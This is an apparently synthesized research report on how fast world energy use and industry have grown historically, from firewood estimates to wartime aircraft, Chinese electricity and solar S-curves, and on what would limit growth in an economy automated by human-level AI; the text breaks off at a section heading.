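# How fast energy and industry have grown, and what would limit their growth after human-level AI

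## The disagreement and the numbers it turns on

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating physical growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Today's economy is limited because people can build more machines but cannot manufacture more workers to run them. If artificial intelligence could do all the work that people do, that limit would disappear, and industry could put most of its output into expanding itself. Some researchers calculate that industry and energy supply could then double every year or faster, and a few expect vast solar collectors in space soon afterwards. Others reply that world energy use has never doubled in much less than twenty years, and that mines, power plants and transmission lines take years to build, however capable the engineers are.

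### A thousandfold in twenty years

*AI Timelines* records a three-hour written debate in 2023 about when AI would transform the world, between Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI. The moderator, Oliver Habryka, asked them when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, and when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. For remote jobs, Kokotajlo's median answer was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. The gap was wider for energy, where Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177.

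Erdil and Kokotajlo hardly discussed the energy question. Erdil said he distrusted arguments with wild conclusions in general, and a thousandfold rise within 10 or 20 years in particular, because he could imagine equally compelling stories for and against it. Kokotajlo replied that models and debate were better guides to truth than wildness, and suggested discussing remote jobs instead. Erdil agreed, which left their readers to argue about energy.

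In a comment on *AI Timelines*, Richard121 put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%. Richard121 argued that humanity used about 180 petawatt-hours of energy in 2022 and roughly a tenth of that around 1920, and that the fastest doublings took about 20 years. A medium or large power plant takes 5 to 10 years to build even without legal obstacles, and although advanced AI might build many at once, it could not build any single plant much faster. Known reserves of oil, gas and coal would last about 250 years at present rates but only about three months at a thousand times those rates, and uranium, even with reprocessing, would add only a year or two. Collecting that much energy in space would take some 20 million square kilometres of solar panels, enough to form a disc wider than the Moon.

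Another reader disagreed strongly, while granting that nothing resembling present industrial society would reach 1,000x in 20 years. This reader worried that a million superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person), commanding an obedient nation-state, might design an economy that grew much faster than any before it. In that case, the reader thought large-scale fusion or a Dyson sphere (a structure or swarm of collectors that captures a star's light) was quite plausible within five years of human-level AI, unless policy or coordination held growth back.

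Fuel is the weakest of Richard121's reasons. Limited fuel rules out burning a thousand times as much, but another commenter quoted a figure of about 173,000 terawatts for the sunlight striking the Earth, which is some 8,500 times the power people used in 2022. Construction time matters more, because any delay between spending and first output slows compounding growth. Still, if a thousand plants can be built at once, the delay on each one does not determine the overall rate. The historical record describes economies that needed human workers, and the two readers disagreed about whether it applies to an economy that doesn't. The reply, though, offered no growth rate and no calculation of one.

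### What counts as AGI

Both readers wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that two of the three forecasters disliked. Cotra expected AI to become superb at coding first, through trained-in instincts like a grizzly bear's for catching salmon. She expected it to learn unfamiliar things as flexibly as a person only much later. Erdil expected AI to meet some definitions of AGI without meeting others, so a system might pass for human in casual conversation but be unable to hold an ordinary job.

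Defining AGI by work and cost avoids most of this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses AGI to mean AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and the term has that meaning throughout this report. That work includes directing robots. One of the 2023 commenters had objected that an AI has no hands and cannot build a transmission line. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), answers that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. The hardware can do skilled work when something competent controls it. People began operating machines remotely to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and have since done so to build underwater and perform surgery.

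That makes physical work *automatable*, but not yet automated. Kokotajlo made the same distinction in the comments. He thought AI might become able to do 99% of all 2023 tasks in the same year it became able to do 99% of the remote ones, but that replacing the workers would take longer. Similarly, Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, because the robots and automated factories don't yet exist.

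### Power, energy and doubling times

Power is the rate at which energy is used or supplied. One watt is one joule per second, and a two-kilowatt kettle uses one kilowatt-hour of energy in half an hour. A year has about 8,766 hours, so 180 petawatt-hours a year is an average of 20.5 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). Shared among eight billion people, that is roughly one kettle per person running continuously.

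The figure refers to primary energy, meaning the energy in fuel, sunlight, wind or water before it is converted into electricity or useful heat. A terawatt of coal burned in a power plant yields less than half a terawatt of electricity. Statisticians also disagree about how to count solar and wind power. Some record the electricity itself, while others record the fuel that a thermal plant would have needed to make it. Estimates of present world use vary partly for such reasons. Binder uses 18 TW in the fourth part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The choice of estimate hardly matters for forecasts on this scale, since going from 18 to 20 TW is about a seventh of one doubling.

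Growth needs slightly more care. If energy use starts at E₀ and grows at a continuous rate g per year, then after t years it is

E(t) = E₀ e^(gt)

and it doubles every 0.693/g years, 0.693 being the natural logarithm of 2. A rate of 0.035 gives a doubling time of 20 years, and a rate of 0.693 gives one year. The continuous rate is lower than the yearly percentage in news reports because growth compounds within the year: a quantity that doubles in twelve months has risen by 100%, but its g is 0.693.

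Public bets give some idea of what growth people regard as extraordinary. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders bet on whether gross world product or world primary energy use would rise more than 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043. Sustained growth of 30% a year would double either one every 2.6 years. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, a pace that would double income in five years if sustained. His side breaks even at those odds if its chance of winning is 20%, so someone could take the bet without thinking such growth probable.

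GDP is an unreliable measure for this purpose. Binder counts physical output instead, because machines that make more machines would cause the prices of goods to fall sharply. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that full automation could bring explosive growth in every intuitive sense while measured real GDP growth fell. Energy use has the conversion problems described above, but its unit, the joule, doesn't change with prices.

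### Ten doublings, or forty-four

The table below starts from 20 TW and applies three doubling times. Twenty years is about the shortest that the world as a whole has achieved. One year comes from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where Binder calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it used present production methods and reinvested all its output. Sixteen days comes from the fourth part and applies only to energy supply. Binder assumes a solar grid designed for quick copying, with storage and 1,000 km of transmission, and includes construction delays. The grid uses some technology that nobody yet makes at scale. He presents the result as a ceiling on how fast energy supply could grow, and adds that vehicles, robots and chips may take longer to reproduce.

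The post *Which occurs first* defines a Dyson sphere as total power use above 17 exawatts (17 million TW), which is about 100 times the sunlight that reaches Earth but less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. The last row is the Sun's entire output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that less than a billionth of this reaches Earth.

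| Target | Power (watts) | Multiple of 20 TW | Doublings | Doubling every 20 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times present use | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000 | 10 | 200 years | 10 years | 160 days |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,650 | 13 | 260 years | 13 years | 210 days |
| "Dyson sphere" at 17 exawatts | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 850,000 | 20 | 390 years | 20 years | 315 days |
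| The Sun's full output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion | 44 | 880 years | 44 years | 1.9 years |

The time needed to reach a target depends much more on the doubling time than on the target. The Sun's full output is 19 billion times larger than the first target, but reaching it takes only about four and a half times as many doublings. The total time is proportional to the doubling time, which is more than 450 times longer at 20 years than at 16 days. Two people who agree about the doubling time will therefore roughly agree about everything else in the table.

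A thousandfold rise in 10 to 20 years, the forecast that Richard121 called wild, means doubling every one to two years. Binder calculates a similar doubling time for an automated economy, about one year if it reinvests everything and about two if people consume a moderate share. Kokotajlo's forecasts put the thousandfold rise some four years after it becomes possible to automate remote work, which means doubling about every five months. Binder's figure for present methods is still six months, even with free labour and every plant running every hour of the week. Kokotajlo's date therefore depends on new technology as well as on robots.

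Each row of the table assumes a constant doubling time all the way to the target, so none is a forecast. Energy industries have usually slowed as they grew, and 1,000 times present energy use would equal more than a tenth of the sunlight striking the Earth, so waste heat might become a problem before supply did. Fast growth could also start late. One reader assumed a constant growth rate for Kokotajlo's projected rise from 2023 to 2031, calculated a 32-fold increase by 2027, and offered to bet against it. Kokotajlo declined. He expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within another three. His median for energy use in 2027 was the same as the reader's, so energy statistics up to that year could not show whose view was right.

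Intuitions differ widely about how much GDP would grow as energy use expands. The Dyson sphere post's author bet Professor Gabe Weil that energy use would reach 17 exawatts before real GDP rose fivefold, which would take about 51 years at the historical US growth rate of 3.2% a year. For the author to win on that schedule, energy use must double about every 2.6 years while measured GDP stays below five times its present level. A commenter replied that building a Dyson sphere would itself imply an economic expansion far beyond fivefold.

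### Possible, achievable, likely

The growth that physics permits, the growth an economy could achieve and the growth people will choose are different things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

The fast side has a strong case on physics. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and no known law forbids capturing most of it. Exploratory engineering means working out what known physics would allow before the technology exists, and Epoch AI gives some examples where it succeeded. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Epoch AI concedes that it picked its examples with hindsight, and that such work can show a plausible way to build a technology without showing when anyone will build it. Epoch AI's essay also quotes Cotra's more recent prediction that a vast population of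 superhuman AI agents would probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research, but it observes that almost nobody has tried to estimate how hard the spacecraft or Dyson spheres would be to build. Binder's solar study was the only public attempt it could name that included explicit assumptions about AI.

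Whether an economy could do it depends on how fast factories can make factories. A solar collector that generates the energy used to make it within days does not help much if the plant that makes it takes five years to reproduce. Binder arrives at annual doubling by assuming automated labour and computing how quickly the whole set of machines and materials that US industries use today could multiply. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also take very fast growth seriously, but they write that it is hard to say anything substantive about the speed because doing so requires so many assumptions.

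Binder accepts that people may decide not to allow explosive growth, but he doubts that a ban would hold. He argues that an automated economy could develop almost anywhere and that a country that permitted one would be vastly richer within a few years, so "someone would say yes". A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with him commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right about the growth calculations, which don't model voters or governments. Binder's argument about competition between countries does address likelihood, but he supports it with reasoning about incentives, not data.

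The distinction makes the 2023 exchange look less like a contradiction. Richard121 gave the probability of an event, while the reply described what would be plausible if AGI existed and nobody restrained growth. The probability of the event is the chance that AGI arrives within the first several years, times the chance that an automated economy could then double every year or two for ten doublings, times the chance that people would let it. If each of these is 10%, the result is 0.1%, and if each is 50%, it is 12.5%. Opinion about when AGI will arrive has shifted since then. By 2025 Erdil had cut his median for the automation of remote work from 40 years to 30, and Cotra's estimate had shortened substantially, while Kokotajlo still expected AGI in 2027. Their reasons were benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and coding agents, none of which is evidence of how quickly a smelter or a solar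 factory could produce another one.

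## How fast energy supply has grown, worldwide and in the fastest countries

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules for the first time in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. An exajoule (EJ) is a billion billion joules, and 600 EJ a year is an average of about 19 TW. Supply rose by 1.7% during the year, or 10 EJ according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. At that rate it would double in 41 years. Demand has risen sixfold over the past 75 years, doubling every 29 years on average, so growth in 2025 was slower than the long-run average.

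### Two centuries of world energy use

The table below uses decade-by-decade estimates from Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*, converted into terawatts. The estimates list biomass (mostly firewood) separately, so growth can be worked out with and without it. As before, g is the continuous annual growth rate.

| Period | All energy (TW) | g | Doubling time | Without biomass (TW) | g | Doubling time |
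|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.009 | 75 years | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.037 | 19 years |
| 1850–1910 | 0.64 to 1.85 | 0.018 | 39 years | 0.06 to 1.06 | 0.048 | 14 years |
| 1910–1950 | 1.85 to 2.86 | 0.011 | 64 years | 1.06 to 2.14 | 0.018 | 39 years |
| 1950–1970 | 2.86 to 6.88 | 0.044 | 16 years | 2.14 to 6.03 | 0.052 | 13 years |
| 1970–2000 | 6.88 to 12.3 | 0.019 | 36 years | 6.03 to 10.8 | 0.019 | 36 years |

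The fastest growth came in the two decades after 1950, when oil use more than quadrupled and gas use rose more than fivefold. The slower period before that included two world wars and the Depression. *World Energy Consumption* (Malanima 2022) estimates energy use for every year from 1820 to 2020, and shows a 14% fall between 1929 and 1932 that took until 1936 to recover.

Growth picked up a little after 2000. From 2000 to 2019, Malanima's world total grew at a rate that would double it every 32 years, and Asia accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Our World in Data's *Energy Production and Consumption* (2020, since revised) puts recent growth at 1% to 2% a year and notes that energy use is falling in many rich countries.

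### Firewood and the 2023 doublings

The sceptical reader of the 2023 debate listed successive doublings of world energy use since 1800 that took 90, 50, 20, 18 and 40 years, but gave 20 years as the fastest instead of 18. The doublings are also only approximate. In the list's figures, energy use rose by 83% between 1940 and 1960, a pace that would double it in 23 years, and by 105% between 1960 and 1978, a pace that would double it in 17 years.

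The list came from Our World in Data, whose world figures before 1965 rest on estimates by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil. It can be checked against Malanima's figures, which give successive doubling times of about 60, 31, 43, 17 and 34 years, starting from 1820. The fastest doubling anywhere in his series took just under 17 years and ended in 1971. The two series give nearly the same time for the fastest doubling but differ widely for the nineteenth century.

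Estimates of early energy use differ mostly because nobody metered firewood. Smil's estimate implies that the average person burned more than 4 kg of wood a day in 1820, and Malanima thinks it was about half that. Malanima's world total for 1820 is 28% below Smil's, even though he also counts food and fodder for working animals. A higher starting point makes later growth look slower. Between 1820 and 1900, energy use per person rose by 17% in Victor Court's series, which assumes a lot of early firewood, and nearly doubled in Malanima's.

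Biomass supplied about half of all energy by the end of the nineteenth century, according to *How have the world's energy sources changed over the last two centuries?* (Ritchie, 2021). Its share had fallen to 11% by 1971, according to Encyclopédie de l'énergie, so errors in estimates of wood use hardly affect the post-war figures. Even the recent figures involve some guesswork, because Our World in Data has no estimates of traditional biomass use after 2015 and assumes that it has stayed about level since (*Primary energy from traditional biomass*, 2025).

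Energy supply excluding biomass better shows how fast people have built mines, wells and power stations. It doubled about every 14 years from 1850 to 1910, starting from very little, and every 13 years from 1950 to 1970, when it was already large. The claim that world energy use has never doubled in much less than twenty years is roughly right for all energy but somewhat too strong when biomass is excluded. Even so, annual doubling would be more than ten times faster than any growth in the record.

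The Energy Institute has also changed how it counts solar, wind and hydroelectric power since 2023. It used to record the fuel that would have been needed to generate the same electricity, so 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of solar electricity counted as about 250 TWh of primary energy. It now records the electricity itself, and *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) explains that the new method applies to the whole historical series. World energy use rose between 2022 and 2025, even though the sceptical reader's figure of 180,000 TWh for 2022 is larger than the 600 EJ (about 167,000 TWh) for 2025. The 2022 figure used the old method and included traditional biomass, while the 2025 figure uses the new method and, as Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026) notes, covers commercially traded fuels.

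Nearly all the fast forecasts rely on solar power, and replacing a coal plant with solar panels cuts the primary energy recorded for the same electricity by about two-thirds. Growth in primary energy will therefore understate growth in useful energy for as long as solar is displacing coal. It also understated growth in useful energy in the past, because early steam engines turned only about 1% of the energy in their coal into work and later ones did far better.

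### Electricity in the United States and China

Electricity is easier to measure because utilities have always metered it for billing. US output, including what factories generated for themselves, was about 6 TWh in 1902, 57 TWh in 1920, 389 TWh in 1950 and 1,640 TWh in 1970, according to official statistics. It rose 275-fold in 68 years, doubling every 8.4 years on average. Growth was fastest from 1902 to 1920, when output doubled every five and a half years. From 1920 to 1970, a period that includes the Depression, it doubled about once a decade.

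For most of this time, customer demand determined how fast supply grew. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1900 and about 80% by 1930. The change took a generation because owners had laid out their buildings around a central steam engine with shafts and belts, and many waited for the old equipment to wear out. Utilities kept finding new customers by building larger and more efficient power stations and cutting prices. That stopped working in the 1960s, when steam turbines neared the practical limits of their efficiency. Fuel prices jumped in 1973, demand growth fell by more than half, and utilities cancelled many of the plants they had ordered.

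China repeated the American expansion on a much larger scale. Its electricity use rose from about 1,350 TWh in 2000 to 4,200 TWh in 2010 and 10,400 TWh in 2025. It doubled every 8.5 years on average, almost the same as the American figure, but every 6.1 years in the first decade. No other power system of that size has grown so quickly. Factories used most of the electricity, and many provinces had to ration it in 2003 and 2004. Power companies responded by building coal plants, which took two or three years each, and in 2006 alone they added about 100 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, more than the entire British system had.

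Demand then grew more slowly, with electricity use doubling every eleven and a half years at the average rate from 2010 to 2025. Companies kept building plants faster than customers needed them, so Chinese thermal plants ran for an average of about 5,300 hours in 2011 but only about 4,200 in 2016.

In 2025, developers in China installed about 315 GW of solar panels and 120 GW of wind turbines. The country's total generating capacity rose by 16%, a pace that would double it in under five years, but electricity use rose by only 5%, or about 500 TWh. Part of the gap arises because a gigawatt of solar panels, limited by night and cloud, produces much less in a year than a gigawatt of coal plant, and part because the new plants displaced some coal. Capacity figures like these therefore overstate growth in energy supply.

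### Small beginnings

Use of a single fuel in a single region has often grown very fast. Asia's oil use rose 30-fold between 1950 and 1970, according to figures in Encyclopédie de l'énergie, doubling about every four years. Asia's total energy use rose less than threefold over the same period and took 13 years to double. Oil had supplied only 3% of that total in 1950, and Asian countries could import crude, refinery designs and tankers from places that already had them.

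North American coal followed the same pattern a century earlier. From 1820 to 1850 its use doubled every 7 years, while total energy use, which was nearly all wood, doubled every 21. By 1850 coal still supplied only 6% of the energy. A small industry can grow quickly by drawing steel, workers and money from a much bigger economy, but it can no longer do this once it is a large part of that economy.

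Energy use has grown more slowly across whole regions than in the fastest countries. One of the fastest regional expansions was in Eastern Europe, including the Soviet Union, where energy use doubled in a little under ten years during the 1950s. Communist planners favoured heavy industry, which needs a lot of energy, and some of the growth was recovery from the war.

### French reactors and American bombers

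Governments have sometimes tried to grow an industry as fast as they could, as France did with nuclear power after the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. France generated much of its electricity from imported oil. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), would order thirteen large reactors within two years, with more to follow. EDF bought nearly identical reactors from a single builder, and parliament and the courts did little to slow it down. Each reactor took about six years to build. Connections peaked in 1980 and 1981, when EDF brought fifteen reactors onto the grid, and by 1990 it had about fifty of the new type.

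French nuclear output rose from about 15 TWh in 1973 to 61 TWh in 1980 and 314 TWh in 1990, doubling about every four years. Total French electricity generation grew more slowly, at a rate of one doubling every 14 years, because reactors replaced oil and coal plants as well as meeting new demand. In Malanima's series, Western Europe's total energy use rose by just 14% between 1973 and 1990. The French utility EDF had planned for electricity demand to keep doubling every decade, but demand grew more slowly. By the mid-1980s EDF had large debts and more reactors than France needed, so it cut back its reactor orders and sold surplus electricity abroad.

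American war production grew much faster. US factories built about 5,900 aircraft in 1939, 47,800 in 1942 and 85,900 in 1943, so annual output doubled roughly once a year for four years. Monthly output peaked at just over 9,000 in March 1944. Merchant shipbuilding grew even faster for a while. Yards delivered about 1.1 million deadweight tons in 1941 and 19 million in 1943, doubling every six months. The standard cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, took about eight months to build at first and about six weeks by 1943.

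These are the closest historical matches to the growth rates in the fast forecasts, and they drew on plants and workers that already existed. Carmakers stopped making cars in February 1942 and turned their plants and workers over to war production. Many people had been out of work, and many factories had been running one shift a day or none. New factories took longer to get going. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941, completed its first aircraft there in the autumn of 1942, and did not approach one aircraft an hour until 1944.

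The rest of the economy could not grow as fast as aircraft output. Steel output rose by about a third between 1940 and 1944. In July 1942 the government cancelled a contract for 200 Liberty ships at a new yard in New Orleans because there was not enough steel for existing yards. North American energy use rose by 41% from 1939 to 1944 in Malanima's figures, which implies a doubling time of ten years, while aircraft output was doubling every year.

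Machine tools are perhaps the most relevant case, since they make other machines. The value of US output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling about every thirteen months. It fell from 1943 because the war factories by then had most of the tools they needed. For three years, toolmakers grew at close to the rate that Binder calculates for an automated economy, but other industries supplied their material and labour.

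The cases look like this on a single basis:

| What grew | Period | Multiple | g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 1950–1970 | 2.4 | 0.044 | 16 years |
| East European energy use | 1950–1960 | 2.1 | 0.072 | 10 years |
| North American energy use | 1939–1944 | 1.4 | 0.069 | 10 years |
| US electricity | 1902–1920 | 9.5 | 0.125 | 5.5 years |
| US electricity | 1920–1970 | 29 | 0.067 | 10 years |
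| Chinese electricity | 2000–2010 | 3.1 | 0.114 | 6 years |
| Chinese electricity | 2010–2025 | 2.5 | 0.060 | 11.5 years |
| French electricity, all sources | 1973–1990 | 2.3 | 0.049 | 14 years |
| French nuclear electricity | 1973–1990 | 21 | 0.18 | 4 years |
| Asian oil use | 1950–1970 | 30 | 0.17 | 4 years |
| US machine tools (by value) | 1939–1942 | 6.6 | 0.63 | 13 months |
| US aircraft per year | 1939–1943 | 15 | 0.67 | 12 months |
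| US merchant shipping per year | 1941–1943 | 17 | 1.4 | 6 months |

Only single products or fuels doubled in four years or less, and the economies around them grew much more slowly. The only whole systems that doubled in about six years were early American electricity and Chinese electricity after 2000, and the American system was tiny at the time.

### Why American utilities are short of equipment

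US electricity demand was nearly flat for two decades before AI data centres began to raise it. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that these centres will need 75 to 100 GW of new generating capacity by 2030 and as much as 1,000 TWh a year by the early 2030s. The think tank calls the pursuit of an energy transition "misguided" and expects natural gas to supply most of the power. Even running continuously, 100 GW of capacity would produce only 877 TWh a year, so existing plants would also have to generate more to reach the 1,000 TWh figure.

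An extra 1,000 TWh is a little under a quarter of what the United States generated in 2024. Adding that much over seven years would mean growth of about 3% a year, before counting other new demand. American utilities sustained more than twice that rate for half a century, but they are already struggling.

Large gas turbines come mainly from three manufacturers. In late 2025 the largest American one, GE Vernova, expected to end the year with about 80 GW of orders and reservations, against planned output of 20 GW a year from mid-2026. A new customer could therefore expect to wait about four years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that US supply of large power transformers, which raise and lower voltage on the grid, would fall 30% short of demand, and that buyers were waiting two and a half years for delivery. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 GW of power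 plants and batteries waiting for permission to connect to the US grid at the end of 2024, far more than the capacity of all US plants then operating. Developers will never build most of those, but recently completed projects typically took about five years from application to operation.

Developers often want to finish a data centre in two or three years, but the grid takes longer, so some now install their own gas engines and turbines on site. The National Center for Energy Analytics thinks that the United States is technically able to produce enough gas and build enough pipelines and power plants, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. It sees no clear way to build transmission lines much faster.

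That diagnosis probably gives too little weight to the turbine shortage, which permits wouldn't fix. But the shortage doesn't reflect a physical limit. American companies have built at the required speed before, adding more than 50 GW of gas-fired plant in 2002. Orders collapsed soon afterwards, and manufacturers who closed production lines then have been slow to open new ones for a boom that might also end. Investing in a turbine factory depends on expected demand over the next twenty years, and manufacturers can already earn good profits from a long waiting list.

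### Which of these limits AGI would remove

Weak demand ended or slowed more of these expansions than anything else did. American utilities and the builders of China's coal plants and France's reactors all ran out of customers while they could still have built more. This weakens the historical argument against fast growth, because a record of how much energy people wanted doesn't show how much they could have produced. In an industrial explosion, the new factories and robots would use the added energy, so demand would keep pace for as long as their owners chose to reinvest. Manufacturers confident of that would have less reason to limit their expansion.

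AGI would also remove the shortage of labour once enough robots existed. The United States had about 8 million unemployed people in 1940 and fewer than a million in 1944, by which time any industry that wanted more workers had to take them from another. In China's fastest decade, some 80 million workers left farming. Plentiful labour seems to have helped a great deal, but Chinese electricity still took six years to double, even though China invested around 40% of its national income and could copy foreign technology.

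Capital would be less scarce in an economy that produced more for each dollar invested, though some people would still have to consume less in the early years. During the Second World War, Americans accepted rationing of petrol, tyres and meat while military spending peaked at about two-fifths of US output.

Permits are different because they depend on what people will allow. AI could write an application in minutes and check a grid connection study in hours, and such studies take up much of the five-year queue. It could not shorten a public consultation or make a landowner accept a transmission line. France in 1974 and the United States in 1942 moved quickly because their governments put speed ahead of objections.

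Equipment is the hardest case to judge. AGI could run existing turbine and transformer factories around the clock and design new ones, but the new ones would need machine tools, steel and copper from other factories that would also have to expand. Wartime planners could build more aircraft by diverting aluminium from civilian uses. In an economy where everything doubles every year, there is no other use to divert it from, so aluminium smelters and the power stations that supply them must also double every year. No country has expanded all these industries that fast, or had enough workers to try.

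## How new energy technologies scale up and why their growth slows

Coal in North America and oil in Asia grew fastest while they were still minor fuels. Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell argued in *Nature* in 2009 that new energy sources generally follow this pattern. According to their two "laws", a new source first grows about tenfold per decade, or 26% a year, for a few decades, until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy. It then adds roughly the same amount every year until it settles at its eventual share of the market.

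Nuclear power fitted these laws well. Kramer (2010), in *Growing Pains of Low-Carbon Technologies*, showed that nuclear output grew about 30% a year in the 1960s, then levelled off over the following decades as it approached about 5% of world energy. The industry's ability to build grew more slowly than its output, since the number of reactors rose only 15% a year and the rest of the growth came from larger reactors. When Kramer wrote, wind power had followed the first law since the mid-1980s and was approaching the 1% mark, while solar power was already breaking that law by growing 40% to 50% a year.

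### Why growth becomes linear

Kramer explained the second law by saying that manufacturers avoid building factories they won't need later, and that owners are reluctant to scrap old plants early. An example shows how strong the first motive could be. Suppose the world will eventually want 1,000 GW of a new kind of plant, and each plant lasts 30 years. Once all of that capacity exists, manufacturers can sell only replacements, about 33 GW a year. But if capacity had grown 26% a year until then, they would have built more than 200 GW in the final year, and five-sixths of their factories would then be idle. Investors who expect this build fewer factories and use them for longer.

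Old plants slow the growth of new energy sources because their construction costs are already sunk. A coal plant is worth running as long as the price of electricity covers its fuel and upkeep, even if a new solar farm would be cheaper than a new coal plant. The new source therefore competes mainly to meet growth in demand and to replace worn-out plants. If demand grows 3% a year and owners retire a fortieth of the old plants each year, a source that won every order for new plants would gain only about 5.5% of total supply a year.

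### How to measure an S-curve

Researchers usually model this path with the logistic curve, an S-curve in which the amount in use at time t is

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when the technology reaches half of it, and k is the growth rate at the start. The amount added per year is kQ(1 − Q/L), which peaks at kL/4 at the halfway point.

Percentage growth, by contrast, is k(1 − Q/L), which falls from the beginning and has halved by the time the curve is steepest. It is a poor measure of how much a technology adds to supply each year. A source that grows 40% from 0.1% of electricity supply gains 0.04 percentage points, while one that grows 20% from 9% of supply gains 1.8 points. We also can't infer the ceiling from fast early growth. Two technologies with the same k grow at nearly the same percentage rate at first, but one that levels off at 50% of supply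 will add 25 times as much per year at its steepest as one that levels off at 2%. The steepest slope depends on both k and L, and expressing it as a percentage of total electricity supply makes large and small countries comparable.

### Peak growth, country by country

*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted S-curves to the 60 largest electricity markets, which produce 95% of the world's electricity, to measure how fast wind and solar grow at their steepest point. Most countries where wind or solar had passed 1% of supply and was growing steadily already seemed to be past that point. The median peak growth rate was 0.8% of total electricity supply per year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. Half of the scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5 °C needed wind and solar to grow considerably faster than that across the whole world.

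The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* adds that only fairly small countries had much higher peaks. The researchers found no sign that late adopters grew faster, and solar seemed to grow more slowly in countries that started late. They had expected faster growth because late adopters could buy cheaper equipment and copy what had worked elsewhere. Their explanation is that whatever delayed a country's start, such as weak finances or hostile politics, also slowed its later growth.

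| Growth per year, as % of total electricity supply | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Median national peak | 0.6 | 0.8 (onshore) |
| Highest peak in a large country | 1.1 (Japan) | 1.5 (UK) |
| High peaks in smaller countries | 1.8 (Chile) | 2.6 (Ireland) |
| Exceeded worldwide in half of 1.5 °C scenarios | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Actual world growth in 2025 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The last row uses figures from the think tank Ember, reported in Argus' *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Solar generation rose 30% in 2025, or about 640 TWh, to 2,778 TWh, and wind generation rose about 200 TWh. Total electricity demand was 31,779 TWh.

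The 2021 finding still looks about right for wind, but it has been a very poor guide to how fast solar could grow. Solar grew faster across the whole world in 2025 than it did in Chile at its peak. A single good year can exceed the peak of a smoothed curve, but solar's share of world electricity also rose by an average of about 1.7 points a year between 2023 and 2025.

The claim about late adopters looks weaker too. Pakistan installed around 10 GW of solar in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*, nearly all of it in small systems that people and businesses put up for themselves. Those panels could generate something like 15 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of what the Pakistani grid supplies. One country can't overturn an average across dozens, but it suggests that panels have become cheap enough for buyers to install them without much government help.

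Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), who include several members of the same group, explained the error in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*. They found that growth in a country often slows after an apparent peak and then speeds up again, usually because the government has changed its policy. This happened in both China and Australia. Growth on a logistic curve peaks only once, so a curve fitted during a lull puts the ceiling far too low. Exponential curves are no better. From data up to 2015, a logistic curve predicted that solar would supply 1.5% of world electricity in 2023, and an exponential curve predicted 12%. The actual figure was 5.3%.

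Jakhmola and colleagues replace the single S-curve with a short acceleration followed by a long, uneven, roughly linear stretch. A companion paper, *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026), puts the end of the acceleration at about 3% of a country's electricity generation. This pattern is close to Kramer and Haigh's second law, applied to countries. Even this model may be too cautious about solar. The central world forecast for solar levels off near 21% of electricity and takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. For a logistic curve, that time is 4.39/k, where k is the growth-rate constant, so k is about 0.22. The forecast's peak gain is therefore about 1.2 percentage points a year, but solar's share rose 1.8 points in 2025.

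### Solar power to 2026

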